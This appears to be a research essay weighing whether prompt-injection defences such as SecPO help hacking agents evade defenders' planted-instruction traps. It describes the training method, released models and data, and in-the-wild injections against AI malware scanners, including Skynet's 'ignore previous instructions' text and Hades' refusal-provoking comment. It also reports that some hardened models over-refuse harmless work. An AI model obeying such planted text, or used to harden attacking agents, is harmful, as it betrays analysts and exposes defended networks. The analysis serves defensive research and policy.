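Other sources have a similar bias. Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* (2026) covers operations from March and April, and investigators found every one through an attacker's error or a provider's monitoring, not the victim's own defences. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that the more capable attackers leave far fewer traces in open forums. Decoys record the agents that take the bait but miss those that recognise it.

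The state groups that Microsoft linked to ARTEX, such as Salt Typhoon, are the operators most likely to harden their agents. No outsider has published their prompts. Microsoft's reports describe what the agents did to victims but reveal little about how they respond to a suspicious line in a server's reply.

Some of the missing evidence may already exist. Check Point has the operators' instructions from ten installations and could report whether any of those instructions warned the agents about planted text. Anyone can also download the public variants of ARTEX and read their prompts and filters. That would show whether the maintainers have begun to harden the variants, but not what individual operators add in private.

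## Who gains from general research on resisting prompt injection

Operators have shown little interest in hardening their agents, but they may still get a good deal of protection from models that developers trained to protect ordinary users. Wang and colleagues sorted 37 papers on prompt-injection attacks by type of target, and only two covered attacks on hacking agents.

Training a model to follow its user and ignore instructions in outside text also makes it keep following a user who has told it to attack somebody else's network. If this training protects the people who run AI agents more than it protects everyone else, research meant to make AI safer would leave companies that plant instructions in their own systems as a defense worse off.

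### How the training produces loyalty

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, describe a recent training method that shows how this happens. They assume that the user is benign and the environment is malicious, and they put attacks by malicious users out of scope. The methods they build on, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, likewise divide the model's input into a trusted prompt and untrusted data. The training goes roughly like this:

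1. The software around the model puts text into labelled slots. The user's request goes into one slot and text from outside goes into another.
2. The researchers take a harmless request that comes with some data, and insert an unrelated instruction into the data. In one sample the user wants a program that finds prime numbers, and the inserted text demands an anagram.
3. The original model answers the request without the inserted text, which gives the good answer. It also answers the inserted instruction by itself, which gives the bad answer.
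4. Training makes the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely when the inserted text is present.

None of these steps depends on what the user wants. If ARTEX put the operator's order to break into the bakery in the first slot and the bakery's web pages in the second, a model with this training would tend to carry out the order and ignore the extra line about opening hours. The model might still refuse to hack, but refusals come from separate training, which an operator can undo in an open-weight model.

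SecPO differs from Meta-SecAlign in how it measures progress during training. Meta-SecAlign uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard formula that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = −log σ(m), where m = β × (log-odds of the good answer in the trained model − log-odds of the good answer in the original model)

The odds compare the good answer with the bad one, β is a fixed setting, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger m gives a smaller loss, so training pushes the model to favor the good answer more strongly than the original model does. Under DPO, both models read the text containing the injection. The original model is easy to hijack, so it is easy to outperform.

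Chen and colleagues replace that bar with an ideal model, which would ignore injected instructions and otherwise answer just as the original model does. Nobody has such a model, but its answers to injected text would match the original model's answers to the same text without the injection, which the trainers can get. SecPO therefore measures the original model on the clean text and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

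In an example with invented odds, the original model prefers the bad answer by nine to one when the injection is present, and the good answer by 999 to one when it is absent. After training, the new model prefers the good answer by nine to one with the injection present, so the injection still works about one time in ten. DPO compares this with the original model's odds with the injection and gives m = β × 4.4, a large improvement. SecPO compares it with the original model's odds without the injection and gives m = β × −4.7, which is well short, so SecPO pushes the new model harder towards the good answer.

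SecPO also trains against stronger attacks. For each sample, one language model writes 240 versions of the injection, aimed at the model as it stands at that point in training. Another model scores them, and training uses the best one.

The search method of Nasr and colleagues had 800 tries at each of 80 tasks for a tool-using assistant. It hijacked a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in 8.8% of cases after SecPO's training and in 78.8% after Meta-SecAlign's. The 8.8% is only seven of 80 cases, so the true rate could be as high as about 17%.

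### Why it would suit a hacking agent

Many defences stop an agent from acting on what it reads, which makes them useless for hacking. SecPO seems to avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues tested it on 60 tasks in which the data has to change the agent's next step, such as checking the rating of some shoes and buying another pair if the rating is too low. The Qwen model completed 43 both before and after SecPO training.

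The method also requires knowing which text is untrusted. This is hard for an office assistant, since an email from the head of department may be genuine. The operator of a hacking agent can simply mark everything the target sends as untrusted.

The benefit may not carry over fully to hacking agents, for two reasons. Chen and colleagues' nine tests of ordinary ability covered tool use, instruction following, science and mathematics, but not hacking. In their main experiments, they also switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, which a hacking agent probably needs. When they used their training data with SecOPD, a separate training method for reasoning models, 15.5% of a fixed set of injections still worked, compared with 7.6% for SecPO without reasoning.

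SecPO also teaches a model to disregard planted text, but an intruder needs an agent that treats instruction-like text as information without obeying it. An agent that disregards such text misses real leads, just as it would with a crude filter. Chen and colleagues distinguish the two aims and think existing ways of preparing training data could help with treating the text as information, so this limitation may not last.

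### What anyone can download

Chen and colleagues released their code, training data and trained versions of three open-weight models. A compressed version of the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 runs on a single high-end graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. Operators with a good gaming computer could therefore run a model that resists injection without training it themselves.

These models are probably weak hackers, though, judging by how the ordinary Qwen3.8-27B did in Tracebit's September test. Operators may get more use out of the training data than the models, because the data also works on models other than the one it was generated for. The researchers generated the injections while training a small Llama model, then reused them to train Qwen in seven hours on eight processors. At the $30 an hour that Tom's Hardware quoted for renting eight high-end processors, training Qwen this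 way would cost about $210. Training GLM-5.3, a much larger model and a much better hacker, on the same data would cost more, and nobody seems to have published an attempt.

Other protections are not public. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers who train models against strong injections at production scale keep their training methods proprietary, and GPT-5.5 combines several private defences. An operator can use these protections only through an account that the provider can monitor and close.

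This matters less if open methods catch up. Chen and colleagues report that their Qwen model, with no other defence around it, matched GPT-5.5 in the test with 800 tries, although GPT-5.5 is at least a hundred times larger. The result comes from the method's inventors, who expect that stronger future attacks may defeat the method. Still, the result suggests that open-weight models have been easier to hijack mainly because their developers haven't trained them harder against injection.

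### Who has stated the worry

Nobody seems to have published the full argument that injection research helps malicious operators. The 2024 Mantis paper came close by stating that its defence depends on whether attackers can make their models resist injection. Schneier's prediction that more attackers would run models without guardrails raises a related concern, but models that don't refuse requests may be no better at resisting injection.

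Help Net Security noted that Tracebit's method makes sense if nobody can reliably "inoculate" attacking agents against injected instructions. If wider research on resisting prompt injection succeeds, that condition would no longer hold for traps that need a model to obey them.

When papers on new defences discuss misuse, they focus on the attacks. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another training method, says the dual-use risk comes from generating and running injections. *CoER* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender against each other, calls in its ethics statement for safeguards on any release of the attacker, its prompts and the attacks it generated. Neither statement covers what a malicious user could do with the hardened model.

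*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) also names only its trained attackers as open to misuse. It calls the work "net positive" and says it gives bad actors no meaningful help beyond what is already public, without offering a measurement to support this. However, its method trains models to resist jailbreaks as well as injections. A model trained this way would be less useful to a criminal than one that resists only injections, at least until someone removes its refusals. It isn't known whether removing them would also weaken its resistance to injection.

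The omission probably follows from how the field defines the problem. If the user is assumed to be benign, the analysis leaves out malicious operators.

### Malware written for AI analysts

Companies that defend their networks also use agents that read text written by criminals. A model that ignores planted instructions would protect these agents too, which is the main reply to the worry that this research helps hackers.

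Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early attempt to use prompt injection against AI models that analyze malware. In June 2025, someone uploaded a half-finished malicious program called Skynet to VirusTotal, a site that checks files for malware. The program contained text telling any AI model that read it to ignore its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point's researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis. The researchers expect more and better attempts, because malware writers developed hundreds of evasion techniques in response to sandboxes for testing malware.

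A year later, criminals used the idea in a real campaign. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes malicious packages that steal passwords and access keys from software developers. Socket counted 471 affected releases across two public package libraries. The main file in the Hades branch of the campaign opens with a long comment containing fake system instructions and text on forbidden topics. A computer running the file skips the comment, but an AI scanner that reads from the top may refuse the task before it reaches the malware.

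Report's *Hackers use nuclear weapon prompts to bypass AI safety systems* (2026), a regional news item relaying a Tom's Hardware article, says that Claude stopped its analysis in tests. Socket calls the trick practical against systems that depend on a model's first look at a file, but says conventional checks still work, including pattern matching and watching what the program does.

Schneier (2026) quoted this description in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, and a reader asked whether Socket's own AI scanner had coped with the comment, since the scanner had flagged one of the packages. That package didn't contain the file with the comment, so the flag doesn't show whether the scanner could cope with it.

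Criminals have also tried to influence commercial detection systems. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March the company found scripts on its platform that tried to manipulate its AI detectors. Its team then tested seven models, and Techzine reports that detection nearly halved when comments presenting the code as safe made up less than 1% of a file. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, showed that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI could run malicious code when a user asked them to check the security of somebody else's software.

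Training like SecPO's should help most against text like Skynet's and hijacks like the AI Now Institute's. It is less obvious that it would help against the other two.

The Hades comment works by provoking a refusal. *The Autonomy Tax* found that some models trained against injection refuse harmless material more often, so this training could make the comment more effective. Chen and colleagues also saw excessive refusals in some commercial models built for security. Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the 60 tasks that depend on outside data, slightly fewer than the untrained Qwen model, and the researchers attribute much of the shortfall to refusals.

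The comments that fooled Cloudflare's seven models mostly claim, falsely, that the code is safe. A model that never obeys outside text can still be misled by such a claim. A criminal who hides malware this way exploits the same weakness as a defender who plants a false version number.

Authorised testers gain as well, because their hacking agents also read text from hostile servers. Both testers and criminals can copy the four protective layers from *Cybersecurity AI*.

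### Adding up the two sides

No study has measured whether this research helps attacking agents more than it helps everyone else. A simple calculation with invented figures can at least show what the answer depends on.

Suppose operators attack 100 targets, 2 of which have traps, and the traps stop 90% of ordinary agents but only 10% of hardened ones. On average, the traps would stop 1.8 attacks by ordinary agents or 0.2 by hardened ones, so hardening lets at most 1.6 more attacks succeed. The true number would be lower, because some attacks would fail without any trap and some operators wouldn't use a hardened model. If only 30% of attacks would succeed without traps, hardening adds about 0.5 successful attacks.

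Suppose that over the same period legitimate agents carry out 10,000 tasks and read an injection in ten of them. If hardening cuts the chance that an injection works from 50% to 10%, the expected number of hijacks falls from five to one.

In this example, hardening prevents four hijacks and allows at most 1.6 extra break-ins. It does more good than harm unless the average break-in is more than 2.5 times as harmful as the average hijack. A ratio that high is quite possible, since a break-in may end with a ransom demand while a hijack may leak only one email.

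The balance changes if more companies use traps. The table shows the extra successes at different levels of use, and compares them with those for traps that hardening hardly affects.

| Share of targets with traps | Extra successes per 100 attacks if hardening cuts the stopping rate from 90% to 10% | Extra successes if it cuts the rate from 90% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 4 | 0.5 |
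| 20% | 16 | 2 |
| 40% | 32 | 4 |

If a break-in does as much harm as a hijack, both sides gain equally when 5% of targets use the first kind of trap or 40% use the second.

The share of networks with planted instructions is unknown but probably very small, since Tracebit only introduced its refusal strings in July 2026. General research on resisting injection is therefore likely to help more than it hurts for now. This argument gets weaker as more companies start to depend on planted instructions.

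The average also understates the harm to companies that rely on traps. If 2% of targets use traps, operators as a group succeed only about 1.6% more often. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that agents can attack thousands of targets and need only a small success rate to be profitable. Such an operator would hardly notice the difference. But a company that relies on its traps would see the share of agents that get past them rise from 10% to 90%.

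More resistant models may also lead people to use agents more, which could cancel some of the benefit. Chen and colleagues say that the risk of injection has held back the deployment of agents. If hardening persuaded people to give agents ten times as many tasks, 100 of those tasks would involve an injection. Each task would be safer, and people would presumably get far more work out of their agents, but the number of hijacks would rise from five to ten.

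### Restricting access

One remedy is to keep criminals from using the most capable models to build injections. Chen and colleagues want these models to refuse such requests. They found that recent Claude, GPT, Gemini and Mercury models do refuse, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash will help. If developers with special permission can generate stronger attacks than criminals can, they could train their models against those attacks and stay ahead.

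This proposal has a drawback for counter-injection that the paper doesn't discuss. Companies that plant instructions for intruders are also building injections, so they would face the same refusals. They could apply for special permission or use one of the willing models, though a small company might do neither. CTech makes the related point that safety systems that judge a request mainly by its content may block legitimate defenders, because investigating an attack can look almost identical to carrying one out.

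Restricting access to the hardened models would be harder to justify. Their main users are ordinary people who need protection, and a provider can't give them resistance to prompt injection without also giving it to a criminal with a valid account. The provider can only refuse to help with the hacking or close the account. It can do neither with open-weight models, and the ICML position paper argues that safeguards against misuse fail against anyone who controls such a model.

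### Deciding what to release

Researchers could instead publish their results but withhold some materials. Withholding SecPO's weights would do little now, since they are already public. The method is also easy to reproduce from its description, because it changes one term in a standard formula.

The training data might be more worth withholding in future work, since generating it takes most of the computing. Chen and colleagues needed 18 hours on 16 processors to train the small Llama model while searching for injections. But small developers who can't afford this search gain most from free data, and withholding it would leave their users without the protection.

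*CoER*'s proposal to release attack tools only with safeguards could hurt companies that plant traps, because they could use such tools to test their planted instructions against a hardened model. Chen and colleagues released a working version of the search method that Nasr and colleagues used. It costs less than $200 to make up to 800 attempts on each of 80 test cases, or less than $2.50 per case, so this testing would be cheap.

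Public attack tools therefore partly make up for what trap-writers lose to public defences. Kurakin and colleagues found that more capable models write more complex injections, so general progress in AI also helps trap-writers.

### Traps that don't depend on obedience

Defenders can also use traps that don't rely on giving the AI instructions, without interfering with the research or its benefits. Most of Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' traps and many of Tracebit's already work this way. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, draws on a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton that compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human testers. The paper concludes that deception still works on AI attackers, though for different reasons than on people. The study counted decisions, so it doesn't show how many break-ins deception would prevent.

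This looks like the most promising of the proposed remedies because nobody has to withhold anything. In the example, it would raise the point where the two sides balance from 5% of targets to 40%.

It may not stay separate from research on injection, though. Chen and colleagues expect future attacks to replace commands with misleading information, such as a false bug report that leads an agent to install a malicious package. They want research on resisting this. Wang and colleagues want defences that keep agents available for work, which would probably include ways to escape endless loops.

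Progress on resisting false bug reports would protect many legitimate agents, since criminals can plant such reports anywhere. But progress on recognising decoys would mostly benefit intruders, because a legitimate agent rarely has a reason to open one. It could also weaken a tool for AI safety. According to Tracebit, Google DeepMind proposes using decoys to detect AI agents that are working against their own developers.
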